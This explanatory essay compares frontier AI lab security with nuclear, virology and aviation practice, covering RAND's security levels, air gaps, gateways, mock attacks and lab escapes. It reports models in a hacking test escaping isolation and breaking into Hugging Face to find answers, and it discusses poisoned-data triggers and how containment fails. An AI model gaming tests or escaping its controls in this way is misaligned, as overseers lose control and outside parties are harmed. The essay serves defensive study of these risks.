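# Security standards for frontier AI laboratories drawn from aviation, virology and nuclear research, and when to work behind an air gap

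## What is being secured, and what an air gap is

Frontier AI laboratories are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that build frontier models, meaning AI models at least as capable as any others at the time. Security researchers worry that someone might steal such a model, or that the model itself might do damage from inside the laboratory. Several proposals for dealing with these dangers borrow from nuclear research, virology and aviation, which have long had rules for work where one failure can harm many people.

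The strictest measure in these proposals is the air gap, which means that a system has no connection to outside networks. Data can enter or leave only when someone deliberately carries it across, for example on a disk. Air gaps are inconvenient because modern software work relies on a network connection at almost every step.

Whether a rule from a nuclear site makes sense for an AI company depends on what the company has to protect, and most of that is very unlike uranium. A thief can copy a file and leave the original in place. The laboratory's main product, an AI model, can also now operate other computers by itself, unlike a stolen blueprint.

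### What a laboratory has to protect

Most discussion starts with model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. RAND, an American research organisation, built its framework *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) around this one asset, partly because a thief gains so much from it. The weights are the product of data, algorithms and an enormous amount of computing (RAND cites estimates of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra). To run the model, a thief who has the weights needs only its architecture, which may be deducible from the weights, and enough computing. RAND put the cost of running it at under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, a thief could also remove the model's safeguards and redistribute the unconstrained version at scale.

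RAND's other reason was that weights are comparatively easy to guard. They fill terabytes, a laboratory can keep them on a few servers, and most people who use them never need to read the whole file.

Algorithmic insights have none of these advantages. They are the techniques and design knowledge that improve AI systems, held in code, documents and people's heads: a better way to train a model, a way to improve it after training with little extra computing, or a method for running it faster. They matter because they reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND sequel (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reports that for language models this requirement halved roughly every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Stolen weights give a thief one working model, while a stolen insight can improve every model the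 thief trains afterwards, if the thief has the computers, data and engineers to use it. Some of the most valuable insights are also very small. Experts at the workshop behind the RAND sequel pointed out that the attention mechanism, the central idea in today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

Training data has less need of heavy protection, since much of it comes from public web pages or from brokers who also sell it to others. A laboratory has more reason to fear tampering with the data than copying. An attacker who can alter data or code during training can change what the finished model does. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues raise the possibility that poisoned data could make a deployed model leak its developer's secrets when triggered.

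The training process needs protection, but it is also a source of danger. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts tasks, often with tools, and receives a reward for success. A half-trained model is therefore running code on the laboratory's machines before anyone has finished testing how it behaves.

### Keeping attackers out, and keeping a model in

Protection can mean keeping attackers out, as guards, passwords and encryption do, or containing something dangerous, such as a virus or an AI model. A single wall sometimes does both, but it is easy to buy a measure for one purpose and assume it also serves the other.

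For its higher levels of protection, RAND recommends a hardware limit on how fast data can leave a system. If the weights fill one terabyte and the only outgoing link carries at most 100 kilobytes per second, copying them out takes nearly four months, which may give someone time to notice. But a working exploit, code that takes over a machine through a security flaw, might take up only ten kilobytes and leave in a tenth of a second. The limit therefore makes the weights hard to steal (and would slow a model copying out its own weights just as much), but does almost nothing to stop a model inside the system from attacking a computer outside it. It also does little to protect algorithmic insights. Even for weights, the experts RAND interviewed argued heatedly about rate limits. Some thought them extremely useful at little cost, while others thought them both ineffective and harmful to legitimate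 work.

Security is protection against people who intend harm, and safety is protection against accidents. Unlike accidents, attackers adapt to defenses. An engineer can work out from maintenance records how often a pump fails and install a spare, but a saboteur who knows about the spare will disable both.

The three industries combine safety and security differently. Nuclear sites need both reactor safety and armed guards. Virology laboratories mainly guard against accidental infection and escape, but also against theft of the pathogen. Aviation's impressive record is mostly in safety, where pilots and mechanics all share the goal, so it is a less obvious guide to preventing espionage.

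Frontier models fit neither category well. OpenAI reported that models taking a test of hacking ability got onto the internet in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers. No person intended this, so in one sense it was an accident, but the models searched for weaknesses and chained them together as an intruder would. Containing an AI agent (a model that acts through tools such as a browser or a command line) is therefore a safety problem that needs security methods. Estimates that assume random failures will probably understate the risk.

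### Sandboxes, isolation, gateways and gaps

People use "air gap" loosely for several arrangements that differ a lot in strength. From loosest to strictest, they run as follows.

A sandbox is a computing environment in which software confines untrusted code or an AI agent. The underlying machine may well be connected to an ordinary network, so a single flaw in that software can be enough to let the code out.

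Network isolation uses software or network equipment to restrict a system's connections, while some physical path to outside networks remains. For example, a firewall might block all traffic except to one approved server. The isolation then depends on the firewall working, the approved server being secure, and the firewall's rules being set correctly.

A one-way gateway, or data diode, is a hardware link that can carry data in only one direction. A typical design puts a light transmitter at one end of an optical fibre and only a receiver at the other. No change of settings can reverse the flow of data.

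An air gap removes the link, which makes it the strictest of the four in terms of network paths. But people still have to move data in and out, and a memory stick can carry files both ways. A gateway that only admits data may therefore be better at stopping weights from leaving than an air gap with careless rules about memory sticks.

Compartmentation means dividing people and information so that each person has access only to what their task needs. It is separate from this ladder because it concerns people as much as machines. A laboratory can compartment its work on an internet-connected network, or let every researcher read everything on an air-gapped one. Compartmentation ranges in strictness from an informal habit of telling only the teams that need to know to separate facilities with no shared staff. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make it the central principle for protecting algorithmic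 insights, which makes sense because an air gap cannot stop a researcher from telling a friend about them.

In May 2024 OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* proposed six security measures for the computing systems behind advanced models. It accepted that cutting systems off from networks is a powerful control, but called "airgap" "an underspecified term" that understates the compromises involved when a service is connected by nature. It argued that weights are useful almost entirely online, unlike the keys to a cryptocurrency fortune, which the owner can keep on a device that never touches the internet. Weights are used to answer requests from users, and researchers need them on research machines to train the next model. Computers also need managing, which requires some kind of access. OpenAI therefore preferred "flexible network isolation", under which AI systems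 can work offline, separated from untrusted networks, where the task allows.

This argument seems right for a model that serves the public, since it cannot do so from behind an air gap. RAND lists five settings in which weights need protection: training, research, a company's internal use, public service over the internet, and installation on a customer's own machines. The argument is weaker for training and research, because researchers' need for access to the weights doesn't mean the weights need access to the internet.

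OpenAI was also right that the word needs specifying, as its own later experience illustrates. The test that went wrong in July 2026 ran in what the company called a "highly isolated environment", according to ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*. The environment had one permitted path, an internal server through which the models could install software packages, and the models got out through a previously unknown flaw in that server. In the terms above, the environment had network isolation but no air gap. OpenAI then paused research runs that could execute code or reach the internet, which it said came at "great cost and delays" to its research.

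### RAND's attackers and security levels

How much separation is enough depends on the attacker, and RAND's framework is meant to help answer that question. RAND's researchers interviewed about thirty experts and reviewed past attacks, then listed 38 attack vectors, meaning ways to reach the weights or get closer to them, in nine categories. These include attacks on outdated software, bribery and extortion, tampering with supplies, armed break-ins and even military takeover. The list also includes digital access to air-gapped networks, so RAND did not treat an air gap as a complete answer.

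The framework defines five grades of attacker by what they can spend on one operation, and five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level should defeat attackers of the same-numbered grade.

| Level | Attacker it should defeat | People and time | Budget for the operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
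| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading cyber-capable institutions, in their standard operations | 100 specialists, a year | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, several years | Up to $1 billion |

Insiders don't fit neatly in the third row, because a disgruntled researcher has far less than a million dollars to spend but already has a badge and a login. RAND grouped insiders with crime syndicates because defending against either costs about the same.

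The experts scored how feasible each attack vector was for each grade of attacker, on a scale of 1 to 5. A defence first appears at the lowest level where the attack it counters scored above 1. Eight of the 38 vectors were rated infeasible for the three weaker grades but feasible for one or both of the stronger ones, so a company preparing only for criminals could reasonably ignore them and be exposed to attack by a state.

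Isolation is introduced in the steps from SL3 to SL5. At SL3, the laboratory assumes that the attacker may be an employee or may have taken over an employee's computer. It reduces the number of people with access to the weights, makes the rest work through a software interface that resists copying, and maintains two independent layers of defence. At SL4, it stops relying on software at the critical points. It isolates weight storage, enforces the limit on outgoing data in hardware, and should use chips that protect the weights even during use, a technique known as confidential computing. It also maintains four independent layers of defence instead of two.

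SL5 calls for eight layers and a completely isolated network. Everyone who enters is supervised, and physical protection matches what the US government requires for its most sensitive intelligence. Security takes priority over keeping systems running, so engineers may not plug in an outside device to find a fault, even when a critical system breaks. RAND made one large exception, for weights in production use, because a model that answers customers has to be reachable. It suggested developing special hardware for that case.

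In mid-2024 RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve at the time and expected laboratories to need help from the national security community to reach it. A 2026 draft standard attempts to specify such a network in detail.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues keep the same five attackers and define a parallel set of levels for algorithmic insights, with 44 attack vectors. A laboratory can aim for different levels on the two scales, such as level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights. Level 4 introduces air-gapped networks for work on insights, along with strict rules on foreign travel and remote work. At level 5, the most sensitive work moves to fully isolated facilities, possibly with living quarters on site, and nobody may belong to more than one of the top compartments. This last rule would hinder research, because AI researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas.

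All these levels rest on expert judgement, which is less reliable for the higher ones. RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but disagreed about the levels above. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. They also disagreed about how many people could safely have access to the weights, with one group insisting on a few dozen at most. The scale is a useful common vocabulary, but it is much less reliable as a prediction that a laboratory which completes the SL4 list will keep out a foreign intelligence service.

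### Has anyone stolen a frontier model?

There is little public evidence on this question. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, found that systematic data on the harms from AI remains limited for most risks. But by 2024 RAND had counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cited press coverage of models from Meta and the French company Mistral. Anyone who has a model's files can leak them without a break-in by passing them on.

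Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for more than 10,000 business customers, suffered something closer to theft. In early October 2026 intruders used the company's internal credentials to get into customer accounts, and in a limited number of them they reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models", according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). In a second breach on 24 October, an attacker who had compromised an outside cloud provider reached Fireworks's development machines and ran an unauthorised program on them, as Greig (2026) reported in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*. The Russian business magazine Инк listed model weights among the compromised data. Greig mentions only datasets and "other AI-related data", so it is uncertain whether weights were compromised, although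 the incomplete models reached in the first breach would presumably consist of partly trained weights. Either way, the victims were customers of a hosting company, and a frontier laboratory's own best model is a different and presumably harder target.

None of these cases is a confirmed theft of a frontier laboratory's own weights, but such a theft could have happened without becoming public. Copying weights leaves the originals in place, and a state that stole them would have every reason to run them secretly. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The lack of confirmed cases is some evidence against thefts by criminals who would sell or publish a frontier model, since they would probably give themselves away, but it is very little evidence against thefts by the attackers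 SL4 and SL5 are meant to stop.

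## How nuclear sites are protected against a specified attacker

RAND's grades of attacker have an older counterpart in the nuclear industry. Since 1979, the regulations of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, have described the attacker that a site must be able to defeat. This description is called the design basis threat. Nobody may run a reactor without an NRC-approved plan for defeating that threat, whereas AI companies are free to ignore RAND's grades.

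### Writing down the attacker

There are two design basis threats. Power reactors must withstand sabotage that would release radiation. Two fuel plants, in Virginia and Tennessee, must also prevent theft, because they handle highly enriched uranium that could be used in a bomb.

The NRC's threat analysts write the first draft of the attacker description. They review the intelligence other agencies send them twice a year, but gather none themselves, and use a screening tool to judge which terrorist capabilities belong in the description. They consult the Energy Department, state governments and the industry, then make recommendations to the NRC's commissioners, who make the final decision.

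In 2003, after the September 11 attacks, the NRC specified a stronger attacker. *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, reports that the analysts working on the change based the number of attackers partly on the size of terrorist cells around the world. They also judged that several cells acting together, as on September 11, might not all attack the same plant.

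GAO found the process generally logical but worried about the industry's influence. The analysts dropped certain weapons from their draft after companies objected that they were too expensive to defend against, or that stopping them was the government's job. NRC officials said the analysts had changed their minds after studying the intelligence further. The commissioners then decided it was unreasonable to expect private guards to defend against two weapons that the analysts thought terrorists could plausibly use, and left those out. The commissioners had no written criteria for what was reasonable.

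The public description of the threat, under *Purpose and scope* in the Code of Federal Regulations, is short. The attackers are well trained, possibly by an army, and willing to die. They may come in one group or several, through one entrance or many, with silenced automatic weapons, explosives and incapacitating agents. They may also use a vehicle bomb on land or water. An insider may help them by passing on information, or by disabling alarms and joining the attack. The list ends with "a cyber attack", without further detail.

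The text contains no numbers. NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2005) explains that the specifics are in separate documents on the adversary's characteristics, which the NRC withholds from the public. Plant operators therefore know what they have to defeat, but outsiders can't judge whether that requirement is strict enough.

The design basis threat is also less severe than the worst imaginable attack. Since 1967 NRC rules have excused plants from defending against an "enemy of the United States", a provision originally written with a Cuban attack on a Florida reactor in mind. In 2003 the NRC did not use this provision to exempt plants from defending against al Qaeda, but it said that private guards could not reasonably be expected to stop every attack, including attacks from the air.

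### From the description to fences and guards

A plant's engineers first work out what an attacker would have to destroy. Reactors have spare pumps and power supplies, so destroying one pump or supply usually achieves little. A target set is the smallest combination of equipment and operator actions whose loss would probably cause serious damage to the reactor core or drain the pool of spent fuel. The guards need to protect only one item in each set to prevent this.

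The rest of the protection depends largely on timing. Fences and locked doors rarely stop determined attackers, but they slow them down. Suppose attackers need six minutes after the first alarm to reach the last item in a target set, and the guards need four minutes to get into position. The site then has two minutes to spare. If the alarm fails, the site may have no time to spare, however thick its walls are.

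NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a proposal to loosen the rules, describes the current requirements. Plants must keep clear strips of ground beside their barriers, light them to a set brightness, search people and vehicles, and have at least ten armed responders. Anyone who wants to enter without an escort undergoes identity, criminal record and credit checks, a psychological assessment and drug testing. Supervisors review these people every year, and staff learn to report worrying behaviour in colleagues.

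The nuclear industry's trade association said security improvements made between September 2001 and GAO's review cost over $1.2 billion, or about $18 million for each of the 65 sites.

The 2026 proposal would replace many of the detailed requirements with a duty to achieve the result. It would drop the minimum of ten responders and, with the commission's approval, let a plant rely entirely on police or other outside armed responders. The NRC estimates that the proposal would save $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on how heavily it discounts future savings. In *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, objected that police have other duties and too little training for such an attack.

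### Staging the attack

A security plan can satisfy every rule and still fail, so the NRC tests plants with mock attacks called force-on-force exercises. By 1998 it had tested 57 of the 68 plants then operating. At 27 of them, the mock attackers simulated enough damage to cause a meltdown, even though the owners had strengthened security beforehand. These figures come from *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it’s September 10, 2001* (Lyman, 2026), a critical history by the director of nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists. The NRC cancelled the programme in the summer of 1998 under pressure from the industry, then revived it after dissenting staff went to the press. A 2005 law made the exercises compulsory at least every three years.

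The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* describes how mock attacks on nuclear plants worked in 2025. Inspectors walked the site, studied the guards' positions and tried out attacks on a model of the plant. They then designed scenarios to target the weaknesses they had found, with help from serving members of US special operations forces. A mock attack team carried out these scenarios with simulated weapons and explosives against a second guard force, while the regular guards kept protecting the plant.

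The NRC completed 33 exercises in 2025 and cancelled three. It rated 30 effective, two ineffective and one marginal. In the marginal exercise, the guards lost part of the target set but saved the set as a whole. No year from 2018 to 2025 had more than two ineffective exercises.

This is a big improvement on the 1990s, although one figure counts exercises and the other counts plants. The tests are also easier than a real attack in one important way, because the guards know an attack is coming. At one exercise that GAO observed, information about the scenario may also have leaked to the defenders. No exercise can show how a plant would fare against an attacker stronger than the design basis threat.

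The NRC is now giving up much of its role in these tests. In April 2026, the commissioners decided to stop staging attacks after the current three-year cycle and instead observe one exercise that the plant runs itself (Safford, 2026, *Staff Requirements*). The NRC's staff had proposed two exercises per inspection because a single one may end quickly, involve few of the guards or test only one line of attack (King, 2026, *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program*).

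The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* defends the agency's wider cuts to security inspections, which roughly halve the resources they use, as a way to concentrate on what matters most. Lyman calls the change to the exercises legally dubious. The 2005 law requires the NRC to mitigate conflicts of interest, and a company that runs its own test has an interest in passing it.

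### Networks that let readings out and nothing in

A separate rule, issued in 2009, covers attacks through computers. Section 73.54 of the nuclear regulations in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks*, requires reactor operators to protect the systems that serve safety, security and emergency preparedness, and any supporting equipment whose compromise would harm those functions. Operators also have to evaluate every change to a protected system before making it.

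The rule leaves the choice of network design to the operator. The NRC's guide to the rule, *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Facilities* (2010), describes one acceptable design, which divides the network into five levels. Level 4 holds the most important safety and security systems, and level 0 is the public internet. Data may flow from level 4 to level 3 and from level 3 to level 2, but not back, and a one-way gateway can enforce this in hardware. Engineers in an office can therefore see the coolant temperature, but neither they nor a hacker who has taken over their computers can send a command to a pump.

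This arrangement suits a reactor because its safety systems need almost nothing from outside. But they occasionally need repairs and software updates, which require someone to bring in a laptop or memory stick. Malicious software like Stuxnet, which damaged Iran's centrifuges, can enter on these devices.

Plants have found the cyber rule hard to follow, even though their systems are fairly stable. In 2025, 26 cybersecurity inspections produced 41 of the 61 security findings at power plants, although nearly all findings that year were of very low significance. The NRC expects the number to fall as the plants' programmes mature. In 2014 the industry tried to have the rule narrowed, but the NRC (2021) refused. However, cybersecurity inspections will now take place every three years instead of every two.

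### Davis-Besse and Y-12

An incident at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio showed why a plant might want one-way gateways. In January 2003 a worm called Slammer was spreading across the internet through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. The plant's firewall would have blocked it, but a contractor's direct line into the company's business network bypassed the firewall. The worm entered through that line and crossed into the plant's own network, where it infected a server that lacked the patch Microsoft had released six months earlier.

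The traffic it generated knocked out a display of the reactor's safety readings for nearly five hours and another monitoring computer for about six. The reactor had been shut down for repairs since the previous year, and older analogue instruments still worked, so nobody was in danger.

No one had aimed the worm at Davis-Besse. A one-way gateway between the business and plant networks would have stopped it, provided there was no other route. But the company already had a barrier that should have stopped the worm, and had lost track of a connection that bypassed it. A laboratory that declares its training network isolated could make the same mistake.

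The Y-12 site in Tennessee stores highly enriched uranium for nuclear weapons. The Energy Department oversees it under its own design basis threat, so the NRC's rules do not apply. Security there failed in July 2012, when three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at night and reached the outer wall of the uranium store. They painted slogans, splashed blood and hammered on the wall before a guard confronted them.

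The department's inspector general found that several layers of protection had failed. The camera covering that stretch of fence had been broken for about six months. The alarms went off, but false alarms were so common that guards had become used to them. Guards inside the building heard the hammering and assumed it was maintenance work. One contractor employed the guards while another was responsible for repairing the equipment, which made it easier for broken cameras to go unrepaired.

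The activists, three pacifists with bolt cutters, never got inside the building, and its walls might well have held out against a stronger group until help arrived. But Y-12's defences were meant for far more dangerous attackers. A company that specifies a highly capable attacker can fail in the same way if its staff stop believing the alarms, and network monitoring also produces many false alarms.

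### What carries over to an AI laboratory

Specifying an attacker would help an AI company for the same reasons it helps a nuclear plant. Engineers need to know which attacks they can leave to someone else, and inspectors need something to test against. RAND's grades are a good start, but a laboratory would have to turn them into specific capabilities, such as how many employees the attacker has recruited and whether it can exploit flaws in common software that the developers don't know about. The description should probably also include the laboratory's own models, because an AI agent with legitimate access that looks for ways around its restrictions is much like the insider in the nuclear text.

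The company should not write this description alone. The removal of weapons from the 2003 draft suggests that those who pay for the defences will push for the attacker to be described as weaker, even when a regulator writes the description.

The nuclear example is least helpful for defending against hostile states, the attackers who worry AI security researchers most. RAND's SL4 and SL5 are meant to stop states, but a civilian reactor's guards are not required to defeat one. The nuclear record therefore supports asking a private company to defend itself against terrorists, criminals and insiders, but it gives no example of a private company stopping a foreign intelligence service on its own.

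Live tests would also work well for AI laboratories, and testing a computer network costs less than staging a mock gun battle. A laboratory could hire outsiders several times a year to try to steal a dummy file the size of its model weights. Nearly half the nuclear plants tested by 1998 failed despite advance preparation, which is a strong reason to try this. The testers should choose the method of attack, and as few defenders as possible should know the date. Even so, a short exercise would be a weak test of defenses against an intruder who stays hidden for a year.

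Theft is harder to detect at an AI laboratory than at a nuclear fuel plant. A plant's operators can weigh their uranium to check whether any is missing, although measurement errors can hide small losses. Copying a model's weights leaves the originals in place, so the laboratory's staff have to notice the theft while the data is leaving. Guards who catch a thief at the gate can also take the uranium back, but nobody can reliably recall a file that has left the building.

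Extra pumps make a reactor safer because a saboteur has to disable everything in a target set, but extra copies of a model's weights give the laboratory more to guard because a thief needs only one.

One-way gateways need adapting too. At a reactor, the gateway lets readings out and blocks incoming commands. A laboratory that mainly wants to keep its weights in would install the gateway the other way round, so poisoned data or malicious software could still enter. The laboratory would also need another way to get results and finished models out.

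The pace of change is a bigger obstacle. A reactor's safety systems do much the same job for decades, so evaluating each change in advance is tolerable. Researchers at an AI laboratory change their software every day, often to see what effect the change will have. If a security team had to evaluate every change first, research would become very slow or the evaluations would become a formality. Advance evaluation could work for the few systems that store weights or control the network's boundary, if the laboratory kept them separate from the experiments.

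Current rules require nuclear companies to keep sensitive security information on computers with no network connection. The NRC says this creates "a significant burden", particularly for firms designing security into new reactors from the start. It proposes to let staff view the information over a network, through software that keeps the files on a central system. It justifies this partly on the grounds that the design basis threat concentrates on attackers other than states. An AI laboratory trying to keep out a foreign intelligence service would face the same burden but could not use that argument to relax its own rules.

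## Virology laboratories, their containment levels and the AI versions of them

Virology is the closest precedent for containing an AI model, because virology laboratories mainly guard against a virus escaping, usually in an infected worker, while nuclear sites mainly guard against intruders. Anthropic openly modelled its AI Safety Levels on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous microbes.

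### How a laboratory chooses its precautions

American laboratories take their biosafety levels from *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, a manual that CDC publishes with the National Institutes of Health. The manual is advisory, although CDC acknowledges that some organisations treat it as a set of rules. Its central idea is that each laboratory should assess the risk of its own work, because no document could list every combination of microbe and experiment.

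Staff start the assessment by asking how easily the microbe infects people, how it spreads, how severe the disease is, and whether a vaccine or treatment exists. For well-known microbes, much of this information is already in the manual. According to the CDC entry on anthrax, for example, the spores survive heat and drying and can last for years.

The laboratory next assesses the procedure. Spinning a virus in a centrifuge can throw fine droplets into the air, so it is riskier than looking at a killed sample under a microscope. The laboratory then picks a containment level, asks a biosafety specialist or committee to review the choice, and checks that the staff have the skills for the work. Stony Brook University's *Biosafety Risk Assessment / Risk Groups* tells researchers to repeat the assessment whenever a procedure changes.

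The same microbe can therefore require different containment levels. A hospital laboratory can test blood for HIV at level 2, while a laboratory growing large, concentrated batches of the virus needs level 3. A draft of the fourth edition of the World Health Organization (WHO) laboratory manual criticizes earlier editions for encouraging people to choose the level from the microbe's risk group alone.

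| Level | Typical microbe | Practice and training | Equipment | Building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Harmless laboratory strains of *E. coli* | Basic hygiene and training in the procedures | Coats, gloves and eye protection as needed | A door, a sink and benches that are easy to clean |
| BSL-2 | Seasonal flu viruses, *Staphylococcus aureus* | Limited access, training with pathogens, care with needles, medical support | Safety cabinets for work that may splash or create airborne droplets | Self-closing doors and a means of sterilising waste |
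| BSL-3 | Tuberculosis bacteria, the SARS virus | Training with potentially lethal microbes, tightly controlled entry | Safety cabinets for all open work, respirators where needed | Two sets of self-closing doors, inward airflow, usually filtered exhaust |
| BSL-4 | Ebola and Marburg viruses | Extensive specialist training, a change of clothes going in, a shower coming out | Sealed cabinets, or full-body suits with their own air supply | A separate building or isolated zone, filtered air, sterilisation of all waste |

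The biggest step is from BSL-2 to BSL-3, where the building starts to help contain pathogens. Fans keep the air pressure inside lower than outside, so air leaks in through any gap instead of out. Engineers check these systems before the laboratory opens and at least once a year afterwards.

BSL-4 is for microbes that can kill, may spread through the air, and have no vaccine or treatment. According to Florida State University's *BSL-4*, close relatives of these microbes must also stay at that level until researchers have enough data to decide whether a lower one would do.

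### Theft and the select agent rules

Biosafety levels deal with accidents. The United States handles theft and misuse under separate laws, which cover a list of especially dangerous microbes and toxins known as select agents.

*Application of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Techniques for Informing Select Agent Designation* traces these laws to a worry in the 1990s that dangerous microbes were too easy to obtain. A 1996 law created the select agent list and regulated transfers between laboratories. In autumn 2001 someone posted anthrax spores to politicians and journalists, and five people died. The USA PATRIOT Act of that year barred certain people, such as those with serious criminal convictions, from access to select agents. The Bioterrorism Act of 2002 made laboratories register the agents they held and submit the names of everyone with access for a federal background check.

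The select agent list and the biosafety levels often don't match, because the levels reflect how easily a microbe could escape and infect people, while the list reflects how useful an agent would be to an attacker. Much tuberculosis research calls for BSL-3, though the bacterium is not a select agent. Laboratories can do routine work at BSL-2 with botulinum toxin, which is on the list.

Lists also leave gaps. According to the legal review *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, the rules cover synthetic DNA or RNA that can produce a whole listed virus but omit shorter dangerous sequences.

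A thief who steals a single droplet of microbes can grow more, just as a thief can copy stolen model weights. The rules therefore have to rely heavily on choosing trustworthy people, and that can fail too. The FBI concluded that the 2001 anthrax letters came from Bruce Ivins, a researcher at a US Army laboratory who was authorized to handle the spores. Ivins died before any trial, and a later scientific review found that the laboratory evidence alone was not conclusive.

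### Four escapes

The SARS epidemic of 2003 killed nearly 800 people and ended that July. Over the next nine months, the virus infected people in laboratories in three places.

The first case was in Singapore, where a doctoral student fell ill with SARS in September 2003 after working on West Nile virus in a BSL-3 laboratory that also handled SARS. An international panel found that SARS virus had contaminated the student's West Nile samples, and blamed poor laboratory standards. The student recovered and infected nobody else.

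In December a military researcher in Taipei noticed spilled waste inside a sealed chamber in a BSL-4 laboratory. He sprayed it with alcohol, opened the chamber and cleaned up by hand, then flew to a conference in Singapore. He developed a fever after the trip. Again nobody else caught the disease, but the authorities quarantined dozens of his contacts.

The third escape, in spring 2004, was worse. Two researchers at the National Institute of Virology in Beijing fell ill. One of them infected her mother, who died, and a nurse, who passed the virus on to others. Nine people caught SARS in all. Chinese investigators traced the outbreak to a batch of virus that staff had moved from the high-containment laboratory to an ordinary one. Staff had treated the batch to kill the virus before moving it, but nobody had properly checked that the treatment worked.

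The fourth escape involved foot-and-mouth disease, which is harmless to nearly all people but spreads quickly among cattle, sheep and pigs. In August 2007 British vets found it on a farm in Surrey, a few miles from Pirbright, where a government-funded research institute and the vaccine manufacturer Merial shared a site. The strain dated from the 1960s and no longer circulated in animals, but both organisations used it.

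Britain's Health and Safety Executive and an independent review led by the biologist Brian Spratt investigated the outbreak, which reached eight farms. They couldn't prove how the virus escaped, but found one route much more likely than the others. Live virus probably entered the site's drains, seeped out of old, damaged pipes during heavy rain, and left the site on the wheels of builders' lorries, one of which drove past the first infected farm. The waste got its final chemical treatment at the far end of the pipes, so the pipes were part of the containment system. People at the site had known for years that the pipes needed work, but had not settled who would pay for it.

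These laboratories worked at BSL-3, BSL-4 or the equivalent British level for animal diseases. In Taipei and Beijing the walls and filters did not help, because someone opened the chamber or carried the virus out. At Pirbright the failure was in a part of the site that few people would have thought of as a barrier.

The Beijing case is probably the most useful for an AI laboratory considering an air gap. The virus left by an approved route, as material that staff believed was harmless. Researchers on an air-gapped network would also have to export code, results and finished models, and would rely on someone's judgement that each export was safe. The current edition of the American manual has a new appendix on killing microbes and verifying that they are dead.

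A failure rate can't be calculated from four escapes, because nobody has a good count of the hours people spend on this work or the infections that go unreported. LIMSWiki's *Biosafety level* cites a Canadian government figure of more than 5,000 recorded laboratory infections and 190 deaths worldwide up to 1999. Many of those date from before modern biosafety levels existed, so they are weak evidence of how well the levels work.

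### What the security laws cost research

Scientists complained about the select agent laws almost as soon as Congress passed them. *Pathogen Security* describes a warning from the microbiologists Arturo Casadevall and David Relman that the rules could hold back research on vaccines and treatments and so leave society more vulnerable to the attacks the laws were meant to prevent.

In *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on select agent research in the United States* (PNAS, 2010), Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez, Veloso and colleagues compared research published before and after the laws on two select agents, anthrax and the Ebola virus. They counted papers, authors and newcomers to the field, and mapped which institutions published together. For comparison, they used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and is not a select agent.

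More people published more papers on anthrax and Ebola, and research did not retreat into a few privileged institutions, as some scientists had feared it would. But authors joined and left both fields at a higher rate than before, which did not happen with *Klebsiella*. American researchers also worked less with foreign colleagues on anthrax research that did not require live, virulent bacteria.

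The largest change was in papers per dollar. The number of papers per million dollars of US funding fell from about 17 to about 3 for anthrax and from about 14 to about 6 for Ebola. Dias and colleagues described this as roughly a two- to fivefold increase in the cost of research.

The laws explain at most part of this, because the anthrax letters also led to a huge increase in funding. Some of the new money went to laboratories that were new to the subject and would take years to publish, and a sudden increase in funding usually produces less research per dollar anyway. The comparison with *Klebsiella* doesn't correct for this, because research on it had no similar funding boom. The number of papers is also a crude measure of the value of research, especially if some of the new work was applied vaccine research that produced few papers.

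Government agencies working with select agents also added their own, stricter programmes on top of the two laws, according to *The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress*. So the study gives a plausible upper range for the combined cost of vetting, record-keeping and inspection, but not the cost of each one.

I would expect the figures to transfer poorly to AI in any case.

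Background checks do not raise the price of computing, which is a frontier laboratory's largest expense. Delay would probably hurt the laboratory more than the added expense, because its researchers would have to wait for permission while competitors would not.

### Anthropic's AI Safety Levels

Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), "modeled loosely" on the biosafety levels. ASL-1 covered systems with no plausible route to catastrophe, such as a chess program. ASL-2 covered the best models of the day, including Anthropic's Claude 2. A model reached ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above to be defined later.

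Each level required deployment measures, which governed how people could use the model, and containment measures, which governed how the company stored and trained it. Containment covered both theft and a model escaping during internal use, two problems that American virology handles under separate rules.

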